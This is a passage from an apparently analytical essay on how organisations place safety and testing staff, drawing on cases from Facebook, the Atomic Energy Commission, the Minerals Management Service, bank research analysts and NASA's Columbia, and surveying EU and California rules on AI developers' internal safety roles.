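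Facebook banned Singh on September 3, according to Reuters' *Facebook bans Indian ruling party politician for policy violation* (2020). This was about three weeks after the Journal's article and six months after the moderators reached their conclusion, so the ban is weak evidence that the company's own procedures worked. Das resigned in October.

Still, an executive might reasonably have decided that banning Singh was too risky. The Indian government had banned TikTok in June 2020 and had a long record of shutting down the internet. *Integrity or Influence?* argues that a platform has to be able to operate before it can operate with integrity. But the size of the Indian market had no bearing on whether Singh met the definition of a dangerous individual. Facebook could have recorded that he met it and then had a named executive override the ban. Instead it left his status "under review", so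 nobody had to defend an override.

### Arguments for a firewall

Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer until 2018, had criticised the structure three months before the Indian story broke. He argued that one policy organisation was responsible both for the platform's rules and for "keeping governments happy", and that its staff found it hard to apply abstract principles when the company also judged them on keeping politicians from regulating or prosecuting it. Outside the United States, he added, Facebook generally hired its local policy heads from the ruling party and rarely from disadvantaged religions or castes. He wanted different vice presidents to represent the two interests, so they would have to argue in the open.

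Muslim employees made a similar case in a letter to management that August, calling the combined structure "fundamentally flawed". One commenter on the Facebook memo pointed out that Twitter kept its content and public policy teams in separate reporting chains. Another colleague agreed with most of the criticism but feared that separating the teams could hasten Facebook's demise, for instance if angry governments banned it or broke it up.

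A firewall might also have achieved less than its supporters hoped. According to the memo, senior executives, sometimes including Mark Zuckerberg, made the final decision on several prominent posts. They would still have heard from the lobbyists even if the two teams had reported to different vice presidents. The evidence that lobbying considerations changed decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that the shared boss was the cause. Nobody seems to have compared Facebook's decisions with Twitter's, which would help to separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of the shared boss.

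The Oversight Board, which the company set up to review its hardest content decisions, considered the same structure in 2022, after Facebook's parent company had renamed itself Meta. The board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* concerned a system that gave politicians, celebrities and business partners extra review before Meta removed their posts. A post could go through five reviews, with public policy staff joining at the fourth, and stayed visible throughout. A final decision took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States.

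The Oversight Board advised that whoever reviewed posts important to human rights should not report to public policy or government relations. Policy staff could nominate people for the protected list but should not decide who went on it, because lobbying gave them "unavoidable conflicting incentives". The board also found no sign that Meta tracked whether these extra reviews produced more accurate decisions. Without such records, nobody can work out how often the policy staff's advice made a decision worse.

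Meta accepted both recommendations only "in part". It replied that public policy staff understood local conditions, that many other departments were consulted, and that no single team determined the outcome. Its operations department governed the protected list and reported separately from public policy, which Meta argued helped keep reviews independent of political influence. That is a good argument, but it applies equally to the people who write the content rules, and Meta did not offer to move them to a separate reporting structure.

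In January 2025 Kaplan took charge of all of Meta's global affairs. Within days he announced that the company would end its outside fact-checking programme in the United States and relax its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Donald Trump, who had long accused Facebook of censoring conservatives, was about to return to the presidency. Kaplan said Meta had been removing too much harmless speech, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes. The Oversight Board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily.

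So the executive who represented Meta to governments was still announcing what its users could say. But Zuckerberg presented the new policy himself. Because he controls most of the shareholders' votes, separate vice presidents could have given him conflicting advice but could not have stopped him.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Governments have built the same conflict into their own agencies. In 1954 the US Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to encourage a private nuclear power industry and to protect the public from it. The same five commissioners licensed reactors and oversaw the programmes to develop them.

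One result was that the AEC did not release a mid-1960s study of reactor accidents until 1973. In 1957 the agency had estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people. When its experts repeated the exercise for the larger reactors that companies were planning, the estimate rose to as many as 45,000. Officials could fairly object that the study described an extremely unlikely accident, but they also worried about how the public would react, and an agency with no industry to promote would have had less reason to worry.

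The AEC had tried separating the reporting lines without splitting the agency. From 1961, its director of regulation reported directly to the commissioners rather than to the general manager, who ran the development programmes. But the development side kept control of safety research. Its head in the late 1960s, Milton Shaw, was more interested in a new type of reactor than in the remaining doubts about existing ones. When small-scale tests in 1970 and 1971 suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core, the regulators had to judge reactors using research that the development side had planned and paid for, which gave them too little evidence to take to the commissioners.

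Congress abolished the AEC in 1974, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to another agency. From January 1975, the people who licensed reactors no longer had a development programme to defend, and they could commission their own tests through the NRC's own research office.

Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, and that the agency sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The accident was not a clean test of the split, because although the NRC licensed the reactor to operate in 1978, the AEC had approved its construction in 1969, and most of the NRC's first regulators had come from the AEC and brought their habits with them. The accident also led to large changes in training and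 inspection, so even if nuclear regulation later improved, it would be hard to tell how much the split contributed.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies, inspected their rigs, and collected the government's income from oil and gas on federal land and at sea. On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing roughly 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the agency because its missions conflicted. Revenue collection moved to a separate office that October. A year later, one new bureau took over leasing and another took over safety enforcement.

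In *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2017) challenged the usual explanation for the agency's weakness, which was that it went easy on companies because it depended on their production for revenue. His earlier dissertation of the same name contains much of the evidence and is particularly strong on tax collection.

The tax collectors and the inspectors hardly worked together. In 2008 about 74% of the agency's business staff were in Colorado, while 69% of its engineers and investigators were in Louisiana. Their computer systems were not fully linked. Government auditors found that when a company corrected its production figures, offshore staff often failed to tell the tax collectors, which does not fit the view that offshore staff were obsessed with revenue.

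From 1997 Congress let the agency keep part of the rent it collected from the industry to pay for offshore work, including regulation. But the rent came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so an official who wanted to protect it had a reason to delay drilling. Congress also fixed the amount in advance, and in 1998 the agency expected to hand about $27 million of the extra rent to the Treasury. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, found that the two halves of the agency had competed for funds before 1997, and that the offshore budget tended to fall when the tax collectors' budget rose. The new money helped to reverse years of cuts to the regulators.

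Tax collection did not thrive at the expense of safety either. Congress and auditors aimed most of their criticism at tax collection, while offshore regulation won awards and general approval until 2010. That approval also shows that outsiders can learn little about a safety regulator before a disaster.

Some inspectors in Louisiana accepted meals, hunting trips and sports tickets from the companies they inspected. One employee explained that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies on the same platforms and grown up in the same towns. A reorganisation in Washington would not end those ties. Carrigan concedes that his evidence on daily operations cannot rule out bias among the most senior officials, who were responsible for both jobs.

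His case is weaker for the agency's other conflict. The staff who leased the seabed and those who regulated drilling worked in one division and relied on many of the same studies. Carrigan accepts that this arrangement made it easier to favour production over safety when politicians and the public wanted more oil, though he gives more weight to their demands than to the structure. Some of the agency's scientists complained that it had leased areas without adequately considering their warnings about environmental risk. This arrangement resembles Facebook's much more closely than the tax office does, because the same managers were judging a risk and promoting the activity that caused it.

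### Comparing 144 agencies

Individual scandals cannot show whether combined agencies usually do worse, because agencies that work well are rarely investigated. Carrigan therefore compared 144 US federal agencies using scores from the White House budget office, which rated nearly every government programme between 2002 and 2008 on whether it met its goals. He separated agencies that combined regulation with other work from those that only regulated or did not regulate at all.

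| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulates only | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Does both | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The combined agencies scored about nine points lower than the rest, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. The gap remained after accounting for each agency's funding and political leaning. Agencies that combined other kinds of work, such as research and grants, mostly did no worse than average.

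Combined agencies' regulatory programmes scored 49.0, against 48.2 for the rest of their work. If these agencies sacrificed safety to their other mission, the regulatory programmes should have scored worse. Confusion about goals did not explain much either, since allowing for how well staff understood their agency's goals reduced the gap by only about 14%.

The scores are open to doubt. Officials in a Republican administration produced them, and conservative agencies did considerably better than liberal ones. The scores also measured success against each programme's own goals, so a regulator with easy goals could score well while missing serious dangers. The budget office had to approve the goals, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

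A more basic difficulty is that Congress does not combine jobs at random, and may put two together because they are hard to do apart. Suppose a combined agency scores 48, and the same work divided between two agencies would score only 45 because each would keep waiting for the other's data. Ordinary agencies with easier work score 57. A comparison would then show a nine-point penalty for combining the jobs, even though splitting them would lower the score by another three points. The error could also run in the other direction. If Congress had already broken up the worst combined agencies, those that remain would make combining look less harmful than it is.

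Carrigan's results are good evidence that regulators with combined roles tend to do worse, but much weaker evidence that combining the roles is the reason. A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), comes closer to identifying a cause. It found that agencies with more programmes performed worse largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people. An official who has to both court a company and punish it is in that position, as was Facebook's policy team in India.

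### Whether a split repairs the damage

The government created the Minerals Management Service to combine offshore work that had been divided between two agencies. Before 1982, one agency sold offshore leases, while another supervised the drilling and collected the royalties. They duplicated some work, neglected other work and fought over who was responsible, and companies took oil without reporting it. A congressional committee welcomed the merger as the end of the "turf wars". In 2011 the government separated leasing from safety again, this time because doing both gave one agency a conflict of interest.

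In Carrigan's formal model, from *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), giving an agency competing missions makes its priorities less clear, but dividing the missions makes their work harder to coordinate. Which arrangement is better in this model depends on how much the two jobs rely on each other.

The record since 2011 doesn't show whether the split improved safety. In 2016 government auditors reported that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The bureau also had new drilling rules to enforce, so any improvement could have come from those. Large spills are too rare to reveal the split's effect. The old agency had one disaster on the scale of Deepwater Horizon in 28 years. At that rate, there would be a nearly 60% chance of no other in the next 15 years even if the split had changed nothing.

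The case for separation seems stronger at Facebook than it was at the Minerals Management Service, although only the agency was broken up. People who lease the seabed and people who regulate drilling on it need the same geology and environmental studies every week. A content reviewer needs a lobbyist only now and then, perhaps to explain a slogan or a local law, and can ask for that help. AI testers probably need lobbyists even less, since a model's ability to help make a weapon does not depend on local politics.

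## What separation costs in access and influence

AI testers need contact with the people who build the model. Suppose a training team decides in March that its next model will run code on customers' computers. A tester who sits with the team hears about this the same week and asks for a log of every command, which takes an engineer one day to add. A tester in another division receives the finished model in June, when adding the log would take ten days and delay the launch. Her advice is just as good in June, but the company is much less likely to take it.

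Keeping safety staff close to decision-makers has benefits besides timing. Staff who have watched a model's training know which strange results are probably bugs and which deserve a week's work. People also consult colleagues they know before committing to a plan, so safety staff may prevent a danger without ever writing a finding. They may also have a powerful executive to speak for them. If the head of the laboratory believes in the testing team, he can get it more computing power in one conversation, whereas a board committee may not meet for another two months.

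This loss of access and influence makes independence look less valuable than it did in the HBOS and Boeing cases. A fully independent team that learns of a danger too late can only report it honestly, because by then nobody wants to change the product.

### Why people tell a blocking office less

Separation can also reduce what people tell a safety office. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled a sender who has information and a receiver who acts on what the sender reveals. They showed that the sender tends to reveal less as the two sides' aims move apart.

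Suppose an engineer sees a model behave oddly and thinks there is a 20% chance of a serious fault. If a model with a serious fault is released, she loses 30 points in reputation and regret. A delay would fix any fault, but she would lose 10 points. If she says nothing, her expected loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6. If the safety office delays every launch that anyone raises a doubt about, she loses 10 by reporting hers, so she keeps quiet. If the office investigates first and delays only for serious faults, her expected loss from reporting is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so she reports it.

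A real office will also delay some harmless cases by mistake. If it delays a share *q* of them, her expected loss from speaking up is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × *q* × 10, or 2 + 8*q*, which is less than 6 when *q* is below one half. The office can therefore keep its power to block and still hear from her, as long as it delays fewer than half of the harmless cases.

She will raise a doubt with the office that always delays only when she thinks a serious fault is more than one-third likely, since 30 × 1/3 = 10. The office's staff will see only fairly alarming reports and may conclude that their strictness is justified. They will not know about her weaker doubts, some of which would have proved serious.

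The example assumes that she cares about the harm. If a faulty release wouldn't hurt her, she has no selfish reason to tell anyone who might delay it, however friendly they are. The safety office would then need to see test results and training records without asking her. If an adviser has no power, people may tell him everything but then ignore his advice.

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira applied similar reasoning to company boards in 2007. In their model, a chief executive who tells the directors more gets better advice but also gives them more to use against him, so shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board.

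### Stock analysts after the 2003 settlement

American investment banks provide a natural experiment in separation. Their research analysts tell investors which shares to buy, while their investment bankers earn fees by helping companies sell shares or merge. Before reforms separated the two groups, bankers at some firms helped set analysts' pay and influenced which companies the analysts covered. Analysts at one point issued 35 buy recommendations for every sell recommendation, according to GAO's *Securities Research* (2012), a review by Congress's auditors.

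In 2003, ten firms settled with federal and state authorities for more than $1.4 billion, and two more settled the following year. *Addendum A*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists the rules they accepted. Research could not report to or through investment banking. The heads of research and investment banking could share a boss only if that boss had no direct responsibility for investment banking. Senior managers set the research budget without the bankers' advice, and the audit committee checked the budgeting process every year.

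Bankers also lost any say in analysts' evaluations and pay. Pay could reflect the whole firm's results but not those of investment banking, and a significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on the quality and accuracy of her research.

The settlement still allowed bankers and analysts to talk. A banker could ask an analyst's opinion of a deal through a research manager or with a compliance officer present. When a committee reviewed a deal, the bankers could join the discussion, but the analyst also had to get a chance to speak without them.

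Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared recommendations from before the settlement and related rules (November 2000 to August 2002) with those from after (September 2002 to the end of 2004). Before the reforms, analysts were more likely to recommend a company's shares if their own firm had recently helped to sell them. Afterwards this difference disappeared, although analysts whose firms had helped to sell the shares were still reluctant to issue pessimistic recommendations.

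But recommendations overall became less informative to investors. Optimistic ones became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. One would expect this if analysts had lost useful knowledge along with the bankers' pressure.

Other factors could explain the loss of information. Many firms replaced a five-point rating scale with a three-point one at about the same time. An analyst who had rated one company "strong buy" and another "buy" now gave both the same rating, so her recommendations conveyed less even if she knew just as much. Firms also cut analysts' pay and covered fewer companies. Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, raise the possibility that analysts hold back from the public what they can tell favoured clients privately. The loss of information fits the argument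 for closeness, but Kadan and colleagues' results do not show that losing contact with bankers caused it.

The evidence on bias is stronger. GAO reviewed six studies of analysts' optimism, and five found that it fell. Share prices collapsed in these years, though, which would have made many analysts less optimistic even without reform. Studies of how informative or accurate analysts were gave mixed results.

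Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, described a study with two colleagues that addresses part of this problem. They compared each analyst's recommendation with the median for the same company, so that a general fall in optimism would not look like a fall in bias. At the 12 banks in the settlement, analysts' bias towards their bank's clients fell by as much as 81%. It remained strong at other large banks, which had to follow only the weaker industry-wide rules.

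The 12 banks had both stricter separation and a recent, expensive punishment, so comparing them with other banks cannot show which of the two worked. Larocque and her colleagues emphasised the higher expected cost of publishing biased research. They also found that the remaining bias at the 12 banks came from analysts hired before the settlement, while the analysts who replaced them showed none. At the other banks, both old and new analysts were biased.

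Separation did not remove every incentive, either. Serafeim, Wu and a colleague (2017) studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks that might later hire them. The analysts' forecasts for these potential employers were too optimistic at the start of the year and too pessimistic by the end, which makes the final forecast easier for a bank to beat. This pattern became stronger after the settlement.

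### Analysts who avoided review

The settlement also created a choice similar to the engineer's choice about whether to speak up. It required each bank to set up a committee that excluded investment bankers and reviewed large changes in analysts' price targets (their predictions of what a share will be worth). UBS defined a large change as 10% or more.

Piorkowski (2024), in *Equity Research Departments' Internal Review Policies and Analysts' Information Production*, found that UBS analysts then made fewer changes above the 10% threshold and more below it. Analysts at Morgan Stanley and Lehman Brothers showed the same pattern, which suggests those banks had a similar threshold. One former analyst admitted to reconsidering a change in order to avoid the delay of meeting the committee.

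New targets that went through review came out later and were no less optimistic than the others. So the committees led analysts to hold back information without visibly improving what they published. The reviewers were the firms' own research managers and senior analysts, so the delay alone seems to have deterred analysts. If an AI developer requires a full assessment only above some capability threshold, its researchers could describe new models as just below it.

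### What remains of the settlement

The settlement's special terms no longer apply. The SEC agreed in December 2025 to end those that remained, according to its *Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025), and a federal court has since approved the change. The main protection is now Rule 2241 of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the securities industry's self-regulatory body. The rule dates from 2015 and covers more than 250 firms besides those in the settlement.

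| Subject | The settlement | FINRA's Rule 2241 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Entirely separate reporting lines | Bankers cannot supervise analysts |
| Pay | No input from bankers, and no link to banking revenue | No influence from bankers, and no link to an analyst's contribution to banking |
| Conversation about deals or research | Usually through a research manager or with a compliance officer present | Firms must set up information barriers, but can choose when to use a chaperone |

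In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, defended easing the restrictions on research analysts at major banks. He was answering Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman who feared that analysts would become corrupt again without chaperones. Cook pointed out that in 2014 analysts from firms inside and outside the settlement had improperly solicited business for the same share sale, so the chaperones had not prevented it. The banks had argued that the old rules interfered with harmless contact, such as passing on a client's request for an introduction, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC agrees to ease long standing research analyst restrictions on major banks* (2025).

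Cook was defending his own organisation's rules. Rule 2241 replaced one of the industry-wide rules that Larocque and her colleagues had found largely ineffective. Rule 2241 may itself change, since FINRA (2026) has held a roundtable with its members on research rules. Still, after more than 20 years, the regulators decided that bankers and analysts could talk more freely as long as bankers did not control analysts' pay or supervision.

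### Columbia

NASA's safety staff depended on the people they checked, yet were too far from them to have much influence. On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch 16 days earlier. Worried engineers asked for images of the damage, but the shuttle programme's managers refused.

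The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes the organisation behind this decision. Each programme paid NASA's space centres for safety support, so its budget affected how much safety work it could "buy". One manager at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety, and had to give an independent assessment of his or her own activities. Safety staff in the groups that handled the foam strike were "largely silent".

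A direct reporting line to NASA's head was not enough to make the agency's safety staff independent. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with that reporting line and authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created the office and gave it the reporting line, but not direct authority over safety staff in the rest of the agency, who still depended on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, and it had changed little by 2003.

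Separating safety staff further from the shuttle programme would have made some of Columbia's problems worse. The investigators found that safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little effect on the shuttle's design. In meetings, the programme's own engineers nearly always had more information than the safety engineers and better means of analysing it. The team that assessed the foam strike had the right expertise, but the investigators thought its lack of a direct connection to the mission's managers was the most compelling reason for the poor communication between them. After the team briefed one group for 40 minutes, the managers' meeting covered the briefing in three minutes.

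The team also had to show the shuttle was in danger before managers would provide the images that might have shown it. An AI tester would face the same problem if she had to prove a model was dangerous before getting the version without safeguards.

### The authority the investigators proposed

The investigators recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Warwick quoted Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The investigators also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct authority over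 the shuttle's safety staff.

The proposal was to give engineers their own authority rather than add more inspectors. One of its models was Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion and had operated reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. There, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, and headquarters staff regularly take posts in the field so that they know the work. The programme's director serves for at least eight years. The engineers and staff are closely involved with the reactors but do not answer to a manager whose main concern is the schedule.

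The investigators also cited the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and does its own engineering analysis. Rockets it had checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches, but the two groups probably differed in their rockets and budgets as well as in who checked them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted NASA to have a detailed plan for the new authority before the shuttle flew again. NASA had already set up an engineering and safety centre, which it described in its 2004 plan as providing independent testing, analysis and review across the agency. In 2005 it created a technical authority under its chief engineer. Within about two years it had changed this into separate authorities for engineering, safety and health, funded from outside the programmes they oversaw. Much of the engineering authority ran through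 the directors of the space centres, so NASA kept the separate funding but spread the power more widely than the investigators had suggested.

The shuttle flew from 2005 to 2011 without another fatal accident, but 22 flights are too few to show that the new system was responsible. If the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight had stayed at about one in 57, the rate up to and including Columbia, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been about two-thirds.

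NASA's technical authority arrangement still needs defending. In February 2026, NASA announced that its outside safety panel had listed technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, alongside its workforce and budgets. The panel's principles for technical authority include both independence from cost and schedule pressure and enough resources, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*.

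### How risk officers gain influence

Anette Mikes spent much of the 2000s observing risk officers at work. For a paper published in 2011, she studied two banks in detail and interviewed 53 risk staff at five others. Some risk departments trusted measurement and kept a clear boundary between their models and the bank's business decisions. Others distrusted the models and gave senior managers scenarios and opinions about new dangers. This second approach brought risk officers into discussions of strategy, but made it harder to distinguish their advice from the business decision.

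With Matthew Hall and Yuval Millo, Mikes then followed risk managers at two British banks for five years. In their 2015 account, risk managers' influence depended on whether they made tools that other people could use and stayed to help interpret the results. Those who did neither tended to end up checking compliance. A risk manager who sent executives a complicated model without helping them interpret it could be independent and correct without changing anything.

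In a 2012 article, Mikes and the accounting scholar Robert Kaplan described three ways to organise the work. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds NASA's robotic spacecraft, independent technical experts challenged each project's engineers on their designs. At Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, a small risk team ran workshops in which employees rated dangers anonymously, and managers used the results when allocating money. JPMorgan's private bank placed risk managers beside the people who managed clients' investments. The risk managers answered to both the business and a central risk department.

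The laboratory's experts did not need to sit with the engineers every day, because a spacecraft takes years to build and its design changes slowly. The private bank's risks, however, could change in an afternoon. AI development is like the bank in this respect, because a team may change a model's training or tools several times between formal reviews.

Kaplan and Mikes warned that this closeness could lead risk managers to "go native" and start helping to make deals instead of questioning them. They expected the senior risk officer and the chief executive to prevent this, but that safeguard is weak if the chief executive wants the deals.

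In 2012 another part of JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, and the bank's own inquiry found that some risk managers there had not felt able to ask hard questions. The field studies show how risk officers gained influence, but not whether organisations that listened to them lost less money. Influence also doesn't guarantee good advice, since chief risk officers may have encouraged American banks to buy more derivatives before the 2008 crisis.

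### Builders, sales chiefs and lobbyists

Testers get most of the benefits of closeness from working with the people who build the product. A tester who reports to the head of lobbying does not learn about a change in training any sooner, and her colleagues there cannot tell her whether a strange result is a bug. They might consult her about what position to take on a bill, but not about how to train the model.

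A safety assurance lead who reports to a policy chief might gain a powerful executive to speak for her. A policy chief who sees the chief executive every day could get a warning to him faster than a junior research manager could. But the policy chief would also decide which warnings to pass on, and his preferences would change with the company's campaigns.

Reporting to lobbyists might also make engineers more guarded. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example expects any doubt she shares with the testers to end up in a briefing for a government, and expects to lose 5 points as a result. Telling even the careful office, which delays only for serious faults, would now lose her 2 + 5 = 7 points. She would still lose 6 by staying silent, so she says nothing.

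A sales chief can give testers useful information, because sales staff hear what goes wrong with a product, as they do at drug companies. But a safety department can require sales staff to report these problems without letting the sales chief set the safety staff's pay.

Testers who work beside the builders may become less independent. The Columbia investigators worried that quality inspectors in the shuttle processing department at Kennedy Space Center would become too familiar with the work they checked. A company can reduce that danger by rotating testers or by keeping the head of training out of their pay reviews, as the banks had to keep bankers out of decisions about analysts' pay. Moving the testers under the lobbying chief would also loosen their ties to the builders, but it would give up most of the benefits of working closely with them and put the testers' careers in the hands of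 another manager with a stake in their findings.

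## What laws and codes require of in-house safety roles

As of early December 2026, no law or code that applies to AI developers expressly forbids a company from putting its safety testers under its head of lobbying. The European Union has the most detailed rule, but its wording weighs more clearly against putting them under the head of research. California requires large developers to publish an account of their governance and protects some testers who speak up. New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Congress does not seem to have passed anything on the subject. Data protection officers and chief audit executives have much firmer protection.

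### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from what those models can do. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that companies can sign as one way to comply. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

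The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four:

- oversight, by a board committee or another independent body
- ownership, by the executives who run the research and products that create the risk
- support and monitoring, which includes risk assessments, by an executive such as a chief risk officer
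- assurance that the whole arrangement is adequate, by internal auditors and sometimes outsiders.

This is close to the three lines model with a board above it, and most safety testers would belong under monitoring. A company can divide the work to suit its own structure, but it is presumed to comply if it follows a more specific version, in which the monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk. The code's examples are research and product development. It does not mention lobbying, which hardly produces systemic risk. A sales chief might be barred from the monitoring role, because selling access to a model lets more people use it.

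If the testers had stayed in DeepMind with Koray Kavukcuoglu as the monitoring executive, Google could not have relied on the presumption, because he also runs research and products. Oddly, the head of global affairs could qualify. Read alone, that sentence of the code could have been a reason to move the team, but there is no evidence that Google moved it for this reason.

Other parts of Commitment 8 discourage the move. Signatories must promote a healthy risk culture, and one listed example is giving safety staff "sufficient independence" to encourage an unbiased assessment. Another is not retaliating, even through a negative evaluation, against people who publish information about systemic risks or take it to the authorities. But these are only examples, so a company that fails to follow one has not necessarily broken the commitment. The retaliation example does not clearly cover a tester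 who insists on her finding only inside the company.

The provision on resources may help testers more. The company's management bodies must monitor whether safety staff have enough people, money, computing power and "access to information and knowledge". Google's transferred testers feared losing this kind of access. For each model, the company must also tell the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, what access and resources its internal testers had and how it decided to go ahead. If weapons testers began receiving models later than they had before a reorganisation, the AI Office could find out.

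A signatory's safety framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility, and each update needs a log explaining what changed and why. The AI Office sees the framework, while the public may get only a summary. Google's published framework has a brief passage on responsibilities that repeats the code's requirement almost word for word without showing how Google meets it.

Other developers were not much more specific before enforcement began. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks on whether they provided for an executive risk officer. The median score was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75% because of its Responsible Scaling Officer. No company had a central function coordinating all its risk management. In October 2026, 15 months after the code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code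 of Practice* (2026) offered a detailed checklist for dividing the four responsibilities. It did so because this part of Commitment 8 most needed clarifying.

### Who signed the code and how the EU enforces it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, but must still comply with the AI Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

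Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The fines are for breaking the AI Act. A signatory that ignored Commitment 8 would lose the benefit of the code, but it could still argue that it had met the Act's requirements another way.

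According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent those requests on August 24, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. None of these actions is known to have concerned a reporting line.

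Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office has to enforce rules whose key terms developers partly define. She argues that companies do not have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions that somebody made. The code partly meets this objection by requiring signatories to track "key decisions" in their risk assessments and show them to the AI Office on request. But an official has to know which decision to ask about, and a policy chief's choice to quietly drop a test may never have been recorded as a decision. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories, where they might hear about such a test.

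### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53; California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its strictest duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

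These companies must publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The act does not specify what those practices are or whom the testers answer to, so a company's head of lobbying may manage the testers.

A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's attorney general can sue for it. If a company promised in its framework that its testers would report to the board, it would have to keep the promise or change the framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company whose framework names no reporting line can change who its testers report to without publishing anything, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

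The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives some protection against a policy chief who rewrites a finding, but the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. "We found no evidence that the model helps a novice" might well be exempt even if the tester had written "we could not rule it out". When a company cuts something from a published document, it must describe the cut and keep the full text for five years. That would help an investigator, but the duty does not cover earlier drafts.

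SB 53 gives stronger protection to staff who report a danger. It covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which fits someone who tests models for weapons risks. It excludes contractors and probably also employees who study only the psychological effects of chatbots. The company may not punish a covered employee for reporting a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, her superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

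An employee who reports a concern must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that it poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A tester who complains that her manager gave her too little computing power would struggle to meet this standard, unless the company had promised her more in its framework.

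An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report. This would help someone like the hypothetical Boeing engineer whose manager lowered her furlough ranking and cited teamwork. She would still have to connect the ranking to her report, but the company would then probably need more than a vague remark about teamwork to defend it.

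Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. They do not have to share a report with an officer it accuses of wrongdoing. A head of lobbying who is an officer would presumably see the other reports, including any complaints that do not name him but concern how his department treats its testers.

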